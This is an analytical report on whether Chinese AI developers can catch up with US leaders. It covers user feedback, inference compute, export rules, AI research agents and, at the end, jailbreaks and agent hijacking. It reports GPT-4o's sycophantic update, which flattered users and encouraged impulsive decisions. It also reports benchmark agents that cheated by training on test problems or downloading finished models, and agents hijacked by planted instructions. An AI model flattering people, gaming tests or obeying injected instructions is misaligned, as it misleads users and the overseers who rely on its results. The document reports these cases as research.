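More feedback from users can make a model worse. For example, on 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery. This was an early assessment, and the update changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of past conversations, so we can't tell how much harm the ratings did by themselves.

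The testing is a stronger reason to doubt the flywheel. In an A/B test, the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the users and released it. The users' approval was genuine, and a feedback loop that followed it would have pushed the model further in the same direction.

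GitHub had faced a milder version of the problem. *The road to better completions* acknowledges that optimising Copilot for acceptance could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. GitHub also began to measure how much accepted text stayed in the code, and reports that its next model raised this by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%. The model differed in other ways too, so the new measure may not explain all of the improvement.

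Both cases suggest that some of the difficulty is knowing which user reactions to trust. A follower with plenty of users may lack the experience to judge this, although OpenAI and GitHub have published some of their mistakes.

### Followers with few users, and followers that buy them

The loop cannot have been necessary at the start. OpenAI had hardly any consumer business when it released ChatGPT in 2022, while Google and Meta had billions of users, though searches and social media posts are a poor substitute for conversations with a chatbot. More recently, Z.ai and Moonshot have come close to the frontier in software, presumably with far fewer users than OpenAI. Much of the evidence for this comes from tasks that a program can grade, where users' reactions should matter least. But Kimi K3's first place on WebDev Arena suggests that a follower can also match users' taste, at least in web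 pages.

Followers that release open weights are at a disadvantage in collecting user data, because other companies that run their models see how people react. Cursor, for example, built Composer 2.5 on Moonshot's open Kimi K2.5, and Cursor got the customers' reactions. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, Composer 2.5 cost $0.44 per task in its fast mode on Artificial Analysis's index of coding agents, compared with $4.14 for Claude Code with Opus 4.7 at its maximum setting, and it outperformed Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 at lower reasoning settings. Cursor credits the improvement over Composer 2 to more training, harder simulated tasks and new methods, so it is unclear how much user data contributed.

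A follower with enough money can buy access to users. SpaceX, whose AI division SpaceXAI makes Grok, agreed to pay $60 billion in shares for Cursor and completed the purchase in August 2026 (Moon, 2026, *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor*). That would be a very high price for data alone, but SpaceX also got engineers and more than 3,000 customers who each paid at least $100,000 a year.

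SpaceXAI used Cursor's data before the sale closed. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* says the two companies trained the model together on trillions of tokens of that data, including records of how programmers work with agents. They released it in July, about three months after announcing their partnership. Grok 4.5 beats Claude Opus 4.8 on several benchmarks in the companies' own chart, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), but SpaceXAI doesn't claim to have beaten its rivals' largest and newest models. Grok 4.5 also trained on new simulated tasks, some of which would have taken hundreds of engineers months to build by hand. The value of the user data would be easier to judge if SpaceXAI published results for a version trained without it.

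A proper test would start with identical copies of one model and give each the same computing power. One copy would learn from all of a service's live users, another from 1% of them, and a third from simulated tasks and paid raters. New users would try all three without knowing which was which, and the developer would check how much of each model's work those users had kept a month later. If the first copy clearly did best, and kept its lead over the second as training went on, followers with fewer users would struggle to catch up. Cursor already has most of what it would need to run this test.

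## Computing power for running models at scale

A follower with many users also has to run its model for them. Chips matter even to someone who only downloads an open-weight model, because many of the best results come from letting a model reason at length, trying a task many times or running hundreds of agents at once. All of these take inference compute, the computing power used to run a trained model, so owners with different amounts of it can get quite different results from the same weights.

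### What more tokens buy

Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Slow Down*, gave four agents up to 100 million tokens on each of 14 open-ended problems, such as packing shapes tightly or speeding up code for a graphics chip. A program scored every solution. Liu and colleagues compared the agents' best solutions so far at each point between 100,000 and 100 million tokens, and turned the comparisons into Elo ratings. Much as on CAISI's scale, a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1, here of having the better solution.

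The baseline is what an agent would gain by starting afresh each time and keeping its best attempt. If one side makes n attempts and the other makes m, each of the n + m attempts is equally likely to be the best, so the odds are n to m that the best one came from the first side. Making ten times as many attempts therefore adds 400 Elo points, whatever the task.

All four agents kept improving up to 100 million tokens. Several initially gained more than 400 points per tenfold increase in tokens because they could build on their earlier work, but all four were gaining less than that by the end. On one packing problem, three separate sessions sharing 100 million tokens beat a single long session by 264 points, or odds of about 4.6 to 1. Moonshot's Kimi Code followed the same pattern as the three US agents, so a follower's model can evidently also turn extra tokens into better work if someone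 pays for them.

Gains in ordinary scores can slow sharply as an agent uses more tokens. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) tracked an agent assigned to improve another model's test scores. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, the first half of the agent's tokens added 51.8 points and the second half added 9.8. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the last 11 million or so tokens added only 2.1 points.

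Diminishing returns limit how much a richer rival gains on any one task. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) uses this formula for the chance of at least one success in k attempts:

log(chance of success) ≈ a × k^b

Here a and b are negative numbers that depend on the model and the task. Suppose one attempt succeeds 10% of the time and b is −0.5. The chance of at least one success is then 48% with ten attempts, 79% with 100 and 93% with 1,000. A leader with ten times the follower's computing power is 38 points ahead if the follower can run one attempt, but only 14 points ahead if it can run 100. The leader can also use its extra computing power to attempt ten times as many tasks, in which case the returns don't diminish in this way.

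Some tasks need a large token budget. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested US models for AISI with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. On FrontierMath, scores kept rising well beyond the million tokens that evaluators typically allow. Newer models usually did better at large budgets, where they solved harder tasks and solved them more reliably. A test with a small budget can therefore hide part of a leader's advantage, but the study doesn't show how much because it included no Chinese or open-weight models.

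The software that runs a model also affects its performance and cost. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to work out. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra at maximum effort scored 62.7% for $26,098 with the standard software. With software that preserved its reasoning between requests and condensed long histories, it scored 98.6% for $17,332. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports a similar effect for GPT-5.6 Sol. With the standard software, Astra scored only 17.5% at low effort and cost more than at maximum effort, $38,166, presumably because it wasted more moves.

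### The hardware for one copy of Kimi K3

Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 2,800 gigabytes (GB) at 8 bits each, or 1,400 GB in a compressed 4-bit format. No accelerator, the type of chip that trains and runs AI models, has that much memory, so the owner has to split the model across several. The table uses specifications from Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*.

| | Nvidia Rubin | Huawei Ascend 950DT |
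|---|---|---|
| Memory | 288 GB | 144 GB |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 19.2 to 22 | 4 |
| Chips needed to hold Kimi K3 at 4 bits | 5 | 10 |
| Chips needed to hold Kimi K3 at 8 bits | 10 | 20 |

These are bare minimums. Five Rubins have 1,440 GB of memory, so the 4-bit weights leave only 40 GB for everything else. Most of that goes to context, because the chips store intermediate results for the text so far instead of recomputing them for each new token. If a long session needs 10 GB of context, five Rubins can handle four sessions at once. Ten Rubins have 1,480 GB left over and can handle 148. Doubling the chips multiplies capacity by 37, which puts an owner with just enough chips at a great disadvantage.

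Kimi K3's design reduces the memory each session needs. Three of every four attention layers, which relate each token to earlier ones, keep a fixed-size memory instead of a growing record. *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works* reports that this method cut memory use by up to 75% in an earlier experimental model. Without such a saving, the 10 GB session could need up to 40 GB, and ten Rubins would handle only 37 such sessions at once.

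Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its own memory, limits how fast the model generates text. Kimi K3 consists largely of 896 "experts", or sub-networks, and uses 16 of them for each token. That is an estimated 50 billion parameters. At 4 bits per parameter, the chips have to read about 25 GB to generate one token for one user.

Batching, or serving many users together, lets them share the reading of the weights, but different tokens use different experts. If each token's experts were chosen at random, a step serving 100 users would use about 84% of the experts. The chips would then read about 12 GB per user, which is still half as much as for a single user. With 1,000 users, the chips would read nearly all the weights at each step, but only 1.4 GB per user. A very sparse model like Kimi K3 is therefore cheap to run only for an owner with many simultaneous users.

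Twenty of Huawei's chips have the same total memory as ten of Nvidia's Rubin chips. With 1,000 users at once, reading the weights alone would limit the Huawei chips to 57 tokens a second per user and the Rubin chips to between 137 and 157. Real speeds would be lower, because the chips must also read each user's context, do the calculations and exchange results.

### One result, millions of users or a research programme

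A company with 10,000 accelerators, each processing 1,000 tokens a second around the clock, would process 864 billion tokens a day, enough for 8,640 agent runs of 100 million tokens each. Nvidia's B300 rented for $7.19 an hour in late November, according to a Bloomberg report in The Business Times, *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*. At that price, renting 10,000 chips would cost about $1.7 million a day, or about $200 per run.

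They would also need a lot of electricity. In Toyo Keizai's *中国依存"が裏目に出た東南アジアのAIデータセンター*, an S&P Global Ratings analyst equates 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), the measure of computing power in US export rules, with about 1 megawatt. Reuters, in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, equates the same TPP with about 750 of Nvidia's older H100 chips. By those figures, 10,000 H100s would need about 13 megawatts.

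The number of runs depends heavily on the kind of token. Most tokens in a long run are usually text that the model has already read, which takes much less computation than writing new text. At Kimi K3's launch prices, 100 million tokens cost $1,500 if they are all output, but $55.50 if 95 million are stored input, 4 million are new input and 1 million are output. If the company's 1,000 tokens a second are output tokens, it could therefore do many more than 8,640 runs with the cheaper mix.

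Matching a leader's result once takes very little of this capacity. Even a model that succeeds in only 1% of runs would probably succeed at least once in 120 runs, which the company could complete in 20 minutes.

Offering the same ability to millions of people takes far more computing power. Li Boxun, chief technology officer of the computing firm Infinigence AI, says a typical exchange with a reasoning model used to take about 10,000 tokens and now takes more than 50,000, according to a Caixin report in The Business Times' *The AI token takeover in China*. A million people who each had ten such exchanges a day would use 58% of the company's capacity. Ten million people would need about 58,000 accelerators, and more at busy times.

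A developer that uses its agents for its own research must divide its chips among those runs, the runs it sells, experiments and training. If a million customers took up 58% of the capacity, the equivalent of about 3,600 runs a day would remain for research, experiments and training. A follower can therefore match a leader's result and still be unable to offer it widely, or be able to do so only by delaying its next model.

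### The tenfold gap in spending

Epoch AI found that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, and that OpenAI spent even more. A company with a tenth of the chips in the example could do 864 long runs a day. It would need nearly six times as many chips as it had to serve the million people.

The figures cover total spending, including training and experiments, so they don't show how much capacity each company had for serving users. A dollar also buys different amounts of computing in different places. MiniMax and Z.ai are far smaller than China's biggest technology companies. ByteDance's Doubao model was handling over 180 trillion tokens a day in June 2026, about 200 times the daily output of the company in the example. Many of those tokens were presumably cheap to produce, but ByteDance clearly has far more computing power than the start-ups.

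Epoch AI tentatively guesses that the overall gap in computing power hasn't changed much over time, which would help explain why the lag in ability hasn't either. It thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years because of export controls and the difficulty of expanding chip production in China.

### Rationing, higher prices and late models

On 19 July 2026, days after releasing Kimi K3, Moonshot paused new subscriptions because demand over the previous 48 hours had nearly reached the limits of its computing capacity, according to The Korea Times' *Kimi K3 developer suspends new subscriptions amid compute constraints* (2026). Existing subscribers kept their access, but many users found the model noticeably slower than the best US alternatives. Speed also affects quality because, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, a model that produces tokens faster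 can do more reasoning in the same time.

The shortage persisted in October, when Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot cut the price for software developers from 20 to 13 yuan per million input tokens and from 100 to 68 yuan per million output tokens. But subscribers complained that they reached their limits after a few complex tasks, according to Huxiu's *KIMI之殇* (2026). One developer compared two 699-yuan subscriptions over 49 requests and calculated that the old plan gave 1.94 times as much use as the new one. This was one person's test, so other users' limits may have changed by more or less.

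DeepSeek also had to ration access. From 15 November, users of its website and app ran into limits on conversations, according to Caixin's *分析｜算力掣肘下 国产AI实验室如何保增长* (2026), an article on how Chinese developers are trying to keep growing while short of computing power.

Other companies raised prices. Z.ai's chief executive said that its prices for software developers rose 83% in the first quarter of 2026, even as usage more than quadrupled. In March, Tencent's cloud business raised prices for its core models by more than 430%. ByteDance doubled the price of Doubao with a new version in June. Price rises are weaker evidence of a shortage than closed subscriptions, because a company may raise prices just to make more money. *Chinese AI firms shift toward monetization* (Chen, 2026) describes developers looking for more sustainable returns after a long price war. But an analyst at the research firm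 IDC told Caixin that the cloud companies made their changes because of supply shortages.

The evidence on late models is harder to interpret. Reuters reported in late November that Z.ai had fallen behind schedule on GLM-5.5, a model of roughly 3 trillion parameters that it had planned to release that month. One anonymous source said the delay was partly due to better defences against distillation. The source also said Z.ai had hoped to finish by the end of the year, but new US limits on renting chips could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Those limits took effect only on 19 November, so they can hardly explain why the model was already late.

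### Rented chips and the November rule

US export rules had long restricted sales of advanced chips to Chinese companies. Under a January 2026 rule, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) considers licences case by case for chips sent to China if they are below limits on both processing performance and memory bandwidth, as Nvidia's H200 is. The bandwidth limit, 6.5 terabytes per second, is about a third of Rubin's bandwidth. BIS still presumed it would refuse licences for chips sent to Chinese companies' sites abroad, according to the Federal Register (2026). But WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that BIS had also advised that providing computing power as a service was not an export, so a Chinese company could rent chips in Malaysia that it could not easily buy.

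The November rule is meant to close that route. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), suppliers now need a licence if they know that chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that gives Chinese-headquartered companies access to more than 12 million TPP. Linked data centres are counted together, and the limit also applies to chips already installed if their use changes. Separately, shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil now need licences, with exceptions for qualifying US companies.

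The threshold is too low for a large service. Even if each of the 750 H100s processed 1,000 tokens a second, a high estimate for an older chip, together they could complete only 648 of the long runs a day. That is more than enough to reproduce a single result and is useful for research, but the same chips could serve only about 130,000 of the people in the earlier example.

China rents 23% of its computing power abroad in 2026, and the share could reach 32% in 2027, according to the investment bank Natixis, citing the Institute for Progress, a US think tank (reported in The Business Times' *US chip controls to hit Asean data centre boom*). Natixis places about two-thirds of the rental demand in South-east Asia, so China would lose about 15% of its computing power if its companies could no longer rent there.

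The effect on some companies would be much larger than that average. Moonshot rents the chips it trains on and prefers overseas providers, according to Reuters. It reportedly expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to at least twelve if it loses overseas access entirely. If a new Moonshot model were five months behind the frontier at release, it would be 17 months behind, rather than 11, just before the next release.

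Followers had felt some effects by the end of November. The Information, cited by Reuters, reported that Moonshot had abandoned a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia and was looking for capacity in Europe. But operators who were already renting out chips have 90 days to get licences, so the full effect won't show until 2027. It is also unclear how many licences BIS will grant.

### Cheaper tokens, other chips and other hosts

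Low prices per token can overstate how much followers can do with limited hardware, because some models use more tokens per task than others. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol used fewer output tokens per task than GLM-5.2 while scoring higher. GLM-5.2 was still much cheaper per task on the Artificial Analysis index, at $0.47 compared with $1.04 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Kimi K3 was only slightly cheaper, at $0.95. Claude Fable 5 cost $2.75. Prices also reflect profit margins or losses, so they don't show how many chips each model needs.

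Followers are also getting more from each chip. The attention method in Moonshot's Kimi K3 made output up to six times as fast in an earlier experimental Moonshot model with a million tokens of context. Z.ai claims that GLM-5.4, a 750-billion-parameter model it released in late November, performs as well as models with two to three trillion. If so, each copy would need a quarter to three-eighths as much memory for its weights as an equally capable larger model. But leaders can use two of Kimi K3's main changes too, because Moonshot has published them. Efficiency helps a follower serve more people, but it closes the gap only if the leader doesn't also become more efficient.

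Chinese chips may ease the shortage of computing power for serving models before they ease the shortage for training them. In 2025 DeepSeek failed to train a new model on Huawei chips and delayed its release, according to Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025). eWeek's *DeepSeek's AI Model Launch Delayed Due to Chip Struggles* adds that DeepSeek trained the model on Nvidia chips instead but kept Huawei's for inference. Huxiu says DeepSeek now reportedly plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips. If they were all 950DTs, they would have as much memory as 80,000 Nvidia Rubins, but only as much bandwidth as about 29,000 to 33,000. Even so, the service would be very large, if Huawei can make enough chips.

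Leaders face scarcity too. The rent for a B300 rose from $4.55 an hour to $7.72 in the year to the end of October 2026, and prices for some memory chips have more than doubled. These increases affect every buyer, though companies with more money can outbid the rest. The new US rule may help the leaders a little, since rents fell 7% in November as Asian data centres looked for US customers to replace Chinese ones.

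A follower short of computing power may do best to let others run its model. When Moonshot publishes a model's weights, a US cloud company can serve it on Nvidia chips, and users no longer depend on Moonshot's own computing power. The November rule covers computing power provided to or for Chinese companies, so it doesn't seem to prevent this. Washington could still prevent it by restricting Chinese models themselves, which US policymakers have discussed, according to Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. Outside hosting also does little for the developer's research, because the host keeps most of the revenue unless the licence says otherwise, and Moonshot can't use the host's chips to train Kimi K4.

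## Ability to do AI research and engineering

At the leading developers, AI agents now do part of the work of choosing experiments, writing the code and working out what went wrong. AI research is an unusual ability because a model that is good at it can help build its successor. Followers that are slow to match it could therefore fall further behind in everything else too.

### The parts of the work

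AI research includes writing training code, running experiments and diagnosing their failures, reproducing other people's results, and choosing what to try next. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which Claude Opus 4.5 did the first two. The agent had ten hours to make Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, better at the short programming problems in HumanEval. It searched the web for training examples, wrote a training program and filtered out copies of the test problems. Its first training run, on 203,178 examples, hit a time limit after almost six hours, when it was 38% complete. The agent cut the data to 20,000 examples, tried again and fixed an error caused by a missing configuration file. By the end, the small model could solve 37% of the problems, up from none. The fees for Claude came to $4.62.

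Public tests cover some parts of the work much better than others:

| Test | What the agent has to do | Main part covered |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Solve seven machine-learning engineering problems under time limits | Training code |
| MLE-bench | Compete in 75 machine-learning contests | Training code and experiments |
| PostTrainBench | Improve four small language models on seven benchmarks | Running and diagnosing experiments |
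| CORE-Bench | Rerun a published study from its own code and data | Reproducing results |
| PaperBench | Replicate AI research papers | Reproducing results |
| Shadow evaluations | Answer the research question of an unpublished paper | Choosing what to try |

Software can grade the first five, but experts have to judge the last.

The easiest kind of reproduction no longer separates the best models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems succeeded on CORE-Bench about 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated it fifteen months later.

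### Whether followers lag further here

The suspicion that followers are especially weak at AI research dates to METR's February 2025 report on DeepSeek-V3. V3 was about six months behind in general autonomy, but on AI research tasks it reportedly only came close to Claude 3 Opus, a model more than nine months older.

When METR tested R1, partly on AI research, it found little improvement. But an extra three months for one model is weak evidence, and it is now old. In May 2026, METR's *Evaluation reports* still listed no evaluation of a follower's model after June 2025.

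PostTrainBench, a more recent comparison, gives each agent ten hours on one Nvidia H100 chip to improve one small model on one benchmark. Each agent repeats this for all 28 pairings of four models and seven benchmarks. The models average 7.5 before the agent starts, while the versions their developers trained to follow instructions average 51.1. An AI judge looks for cheating, and a run it catches gets the model's starting score. Some agents cheated by training the model on the test problems or by downloading a finished version of it.

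The March 2026 results depended heavily on the agent software. Most of the leaders' models ran in their own developers' software, while nearly all the followers' models ran in OpenCode, an open-source alternative.

| Model | Company's own software | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | – | 21.6 |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Max | 19.7 | 7.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1 | 14.9 |
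| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17.1 | 17.3 |
| GLM-5 | – | 13.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | – | 10.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.9 | – |
| MiniMax M2.5 | – | 9.5 |
| GLM-4.7 | – | 7.5 |

GLM-5, from February 2026, scored below three leading models from November 2025 and above Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. This suggests a lag of three to five months, about the same as followers' overall lag. But OpenCode lowered GPT-5.1 Codex Max's score almost to that of an untrained model, and it may have lowered some followers' scores too. Each follower's model was also run only once.

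By the summer the followers had nearly caught up on this test. *TrainExplorer* (2026), by researchers at Alibaba and several Chinese universities and institutes, compiles newer public results in which GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 ran in Anthropic's Claude Code. The last column below shows the average without BFCL, which tests whether models call software functions correctly. The other six benchmarks keep the same relative weights.

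| Model | PostTrainBench | Without function calling |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.2 | 31.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 32.9 | 31.8 |
| Kimi K3 | 32.0 | 33.8 |
| GLM-5.2 | 31.7 | 30.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28.6 | 24.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27.2 | 24.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 19.0 | 18.6 |

On PostTrainBench, GLM-5.2 beat both leading models from April and came 1.2 points behind Opus 4.8, which was less than three weeks older. That difference may be chance, since repeated runs of the same agent in March typically varied by about two points. GPT-5.2, the six-month-old model that CAISI considered GLM-5.2's equal overall, had scored only 21.4. Similarly, GLM-5.2 was four points behind GPT-5.5 on the general Artificial Analysis index, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, but more than four points ahead on PostTrainBench.

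Kimi K3 trailed Opus 4.8, a model about seven weeks older, by one point. By comparison, Kimi K3's overall lag on the Epoch index was more than four months. It trailed GPT-5.6 Sol by more, but only because of function calling, where the models it trained averaged 9.7% and those GPT-5.6 Sol trained averaged 94.4%. Most of Kimi K3's attempts may have failed outright, or the judge may have disqualified them, since either would leave a small model near its starting score of 1.5%. The failures would still matter to a company that wants an agent to run experiments unattended.

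The newer results leave out Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Fable 5. If Mythos Preview could already have scored 32 in April, GLM-5.2's lag would be at least ten weeks, which is still much less than six months.

Better agent software can matter more than the choice of model. *TrainExplorer* raised GLM-5.2's score from 31.7 to 39.0, above GPT-5.6 Sol, by organising how the model planned and tested its ideas. GLM-4.7 scored no better than an untrained model when it ran in OpenCode, but reached 33.4 in a system that helps an agent write training data. Leaders' models benefit too, as GPT-5.4 gained almost eight points from a third system. Nobody seems to have run the newest leading models in *TrainExplorer*'s software, and GLM-5.2's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol might disappear if somebody did.

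PostTrainBench is also public, so developers can prepare for it. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) presents a system that generates similar practice tasks, so that a model can learn the skill itself and depend less on elaborate software.

On this evidence, followers don't lag further in AI research than in other capabilities, and they may lag less in short training experiments. But those experiments use models of at most 4 billion parameters, each trained to do well on a single benchmark. An agent could do well in them and still be of little help in training a model a thousand times larger to do many things. A held-out test of larger research projects, with leaders' and followers' models run in equally good software, would be much more informative.

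### Choosing what to try

Even the leaders' agents struggle with the part of research that no program can grade. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each paper, it had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to rented chips. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded its work as conference reviewers would.

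They rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 on a six-point scale. The agent had done all the engineering without help. It surveyed the literature, repaired crashed machines and ran hundreds of experiments, and the human authors recognised some of its ideas as similar to their own first attempts. But it gave up its best ideas after small, weak experiments. On one project it planned to spend 36 to 48 hours trying three methods, but settled on the first after five hours. Its own reviewing program never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. The agent responded by adding caveats to its claims, and it finished with more than half its budget unspent.

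A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's own agent software, went wrong in much the same ways. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own views on how to answer the questions, which could have made them harsher. Two projects are also a very small sample. The study suggests that in the summer of 2026 the leaders' public models had little skill at open-ended research for followers to copy, but it doesn't measure a lag, because Kirgis and colleagues tested no follower's model. Newer models may well do better, and the group plans to test some of them.

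Software can supply some of the missing judgement. *TrainExplorer* gives the agent a library of more than 300 research papers to choose methods from, and makes it change one component at a time so that it can tell what helped. With it, GLM-5.2 changed its training method or data source between consecutive training runs 37.5% of the time, compared with 9.5% in Claude Code. In a trial on one small model, removing the planning stage cut the average score from 37.8 to 32.5. The library contains only published methods, so it suits a follower better than a developer looking for new ones.

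This weakness matters less if frontier research consists mostly of improving measurable scores, because followers already have agents that do that well, at least on a small scale. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of frontier research is this kind of work and how much is open-ended.

### What the leaders report about themselves

The leaders' internal figures suggest much faster progress. By Anthropic's index, Claude "led" less than 1% of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, and a model may overrate work that resembles its own. The index also measures a share of the work, and the 26% that Claude led could be the easiest part.

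In an Anthropic test of how much a model can speed up a piece of training code, an earlier Claude model made the code about 3 times faster and a later one made it about 52 times faster. Agents are strongest on tasks like this one, which have a clear score. But Anthropic has found no sustained doubling in the pace of its own progress.

Code review is one reason faster coding might not produce faster progress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude now produces so much code that human review has become the constraint. Suppose writing code takes 40% of a researcher's time and Claude makes it eight times as fast. The other 60% takes as long as before, so the whole job takes 65% of the original time and goes about 1.5 times as fast. Even if writing code took no time, the job would go only about 1.7 times as fast.

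Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, collect several other figures:

| Measure | Reported change | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per Anthropic engineer per day | about 8 times as many lines from 2024 to the second quarter of 2026 | More lines may not mean more progress |
| Anthropic staff's productivity with Claude | about 4 times | Staff estimated it themselves |
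| Technical workers' productivity with AI, in a METR survey | 1.4 to 2 times | Also self-reported |
| Research decisions on which Claude beat people | 50% for 2025 models, 64% for Mythos Preview | Anthropic ran the comparison |
| Share of OpenAI's research computing that runs coding agents | 100 times as large after six months | The starting share must have been below 1% |

OpenAI has also said that GPT-5.6 Sol helped with the later training of a smaller model, Luna, and saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the model's 81-page safety report doesn't mention this.

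Some of these claims probably describe real gains. But a company that says its models are speeding up its research is also advertising those models, and none of the figures compares a leader with a follower. Followers use their models in similar ways. DeepSeek's agents, for example, help build its next models by creating and checking coding tasks for training, though DeepSeek claims less than Anthropic does.

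### Whether research agents widen a lead

The argument that AI research agents widen a leader's advantage is that a leader with better agents makes discoveries faster, uses them to build still better agents and moves further ahead. This requires the leader to have better agents than its rivals and more computing power to run them and their experiments. It also requires that rivals can't rent agents that are just as good.

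PostTrainBench gives little support to the first condition, at least for publicly available agents. The second has stronger support, since leaders have roughly ten times as much computing power as the followers for which estimates exist. The chips for experiments can cost more than the agent that runs them. A full set of PostTrainBench runs took up to $840 of rented chips, compared with $600 to $750 in fees for Opus 4.6 and about $170 for GLM-5. Experiments on large models cost far more, and GLM-5's developer, Z.ai, had total revenue of $105 million in 2025, according to CAISI.

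These two conditions work against each other to some extent. If research is limited by a shortage of chips for experiments, a better agent mostly produces more ideas that have to wait to be tested. The leader would still be ahead, but because of the chips it already had. Better agents would widen its lead most if they were good at picking the few experiments worth running, but the agents in the shadow evaluations lacked this skill.

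A public release weakens the third condition, because a follower can then pay to use the leader's agent in its own research. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, though, and a developer might not want to send unpublished research code to a rival's servers. But a follower that can use GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 may not need to rent the leader's agent.

Keeping a model for internal use restores the advantage for a while. Anthropic's staff had some version of Mythos Preview about three and a half months before the public could use Fable 5. If this let Anthropic work 20% faster than it could have with public models, it gained about three weeks of progress, or seven to eight weeks if it worked 50% faster. The gain could accumulate if this happened with every new model, though followers would recover some of it by copying what Anthropic found.

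Cunningham and colleagues estimate whether the feedback is strong enough to keep AI progress accelerating without more staff or chips. They assume that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, so that a given level of ability requires a third as much computation, and that research effort has had to triple each year to achieve this. On their figures, tripling efficiency adds about 7 points to a model's score on the Epoch index. To keep up the pace, those 7 points would have to triple research effort, so each point would have to raise it by about 15%.

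Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each point of ability actually raises research effort by 9%. They get this by spreading the fourfold gain reported by Anthropic's staff over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when the benefit was close to zero, and Opus 4.8. At that rate, 7 points would raise research effort by about 80%, well short of a tripling. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. The gain of 1.4 to 2 times in METR's survey would give only 2 to 4% per point by the same calculation. But they also think the effect has been growing as models improve, and they don't rule out that it will soon pass the threshold. They stress that there is hardly any direct evidence on how much an extra point of ability adds to research.

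Below the threshold, better research agents can't produce a runaway lead by themselves, but they still increase what a developer gets from extra staff and chips. This favours developers that can afford more of both.

The gains may also come in bursts. Suppose training depends on two processes that each use half the computing power, and agents can improve only one of them. If they cut the computing power for that process to almost nothing, the total would fall by about half, but progress would then stop until somebody improved the other process. Followers would have time to catch up between bursts.

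Faster research could widen the gap in ability even if the lag in months stayed the same. At the frontier's pace of 16 points a year on the Epoch index, a six-month lag is a gap of 8 points. If research agents doubled that pace, the same lag would be a gap of 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues likewise warn that a small difference in technical skill could become a large difference in power during a rapid acceleration.

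The follower would have to copy discoveries twice as fast to stay only six months behind, and research agents might help it do so. Today's agents are good at rerunning published work, adapting known methods and improving a measurable score, but poor at choosing new ideas to try, so for now they are more useful for following than for leading. A follower would still need enough chips to run the experiments, and this advantage for followers would shrink if agents learned to choose good research questions.

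## Resistance to jailbreaks and agent hijacking

The tests covered so far measure how well a model does what someone asks. A model in public use should also refuse some requests, and an agent that reads a stranger's email shouldn't follow instructions in it. In 2025 DeepSeek's models were far worse than leading US models at both. Followers have since improved, but more against some kinds of attack than others.

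### Refusals, jailbreaks and hijacking

In a refusal test, an evaluator sends a model openly harmful requests and counts how many it declines. A jailbreak test presents such requests in a form designed to get past the refusal. The user is the attacker in both tests. In agent hijacking, someone else attacks the user by planting instructions in an email, web page or file, which the agent follows instead of doing its job.

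A model can be good at one of these and bad at another. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the US open-weight developer Reflection AI, compares many open-weight models on all of them. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b declined 78% of harmful requests about biological weapons, but a standard attack hijacked it in about a third of attempts. DeepSeek V4 Pro declined only 44% of the same requests, yet the attack hijacked it less than 1% of the time.

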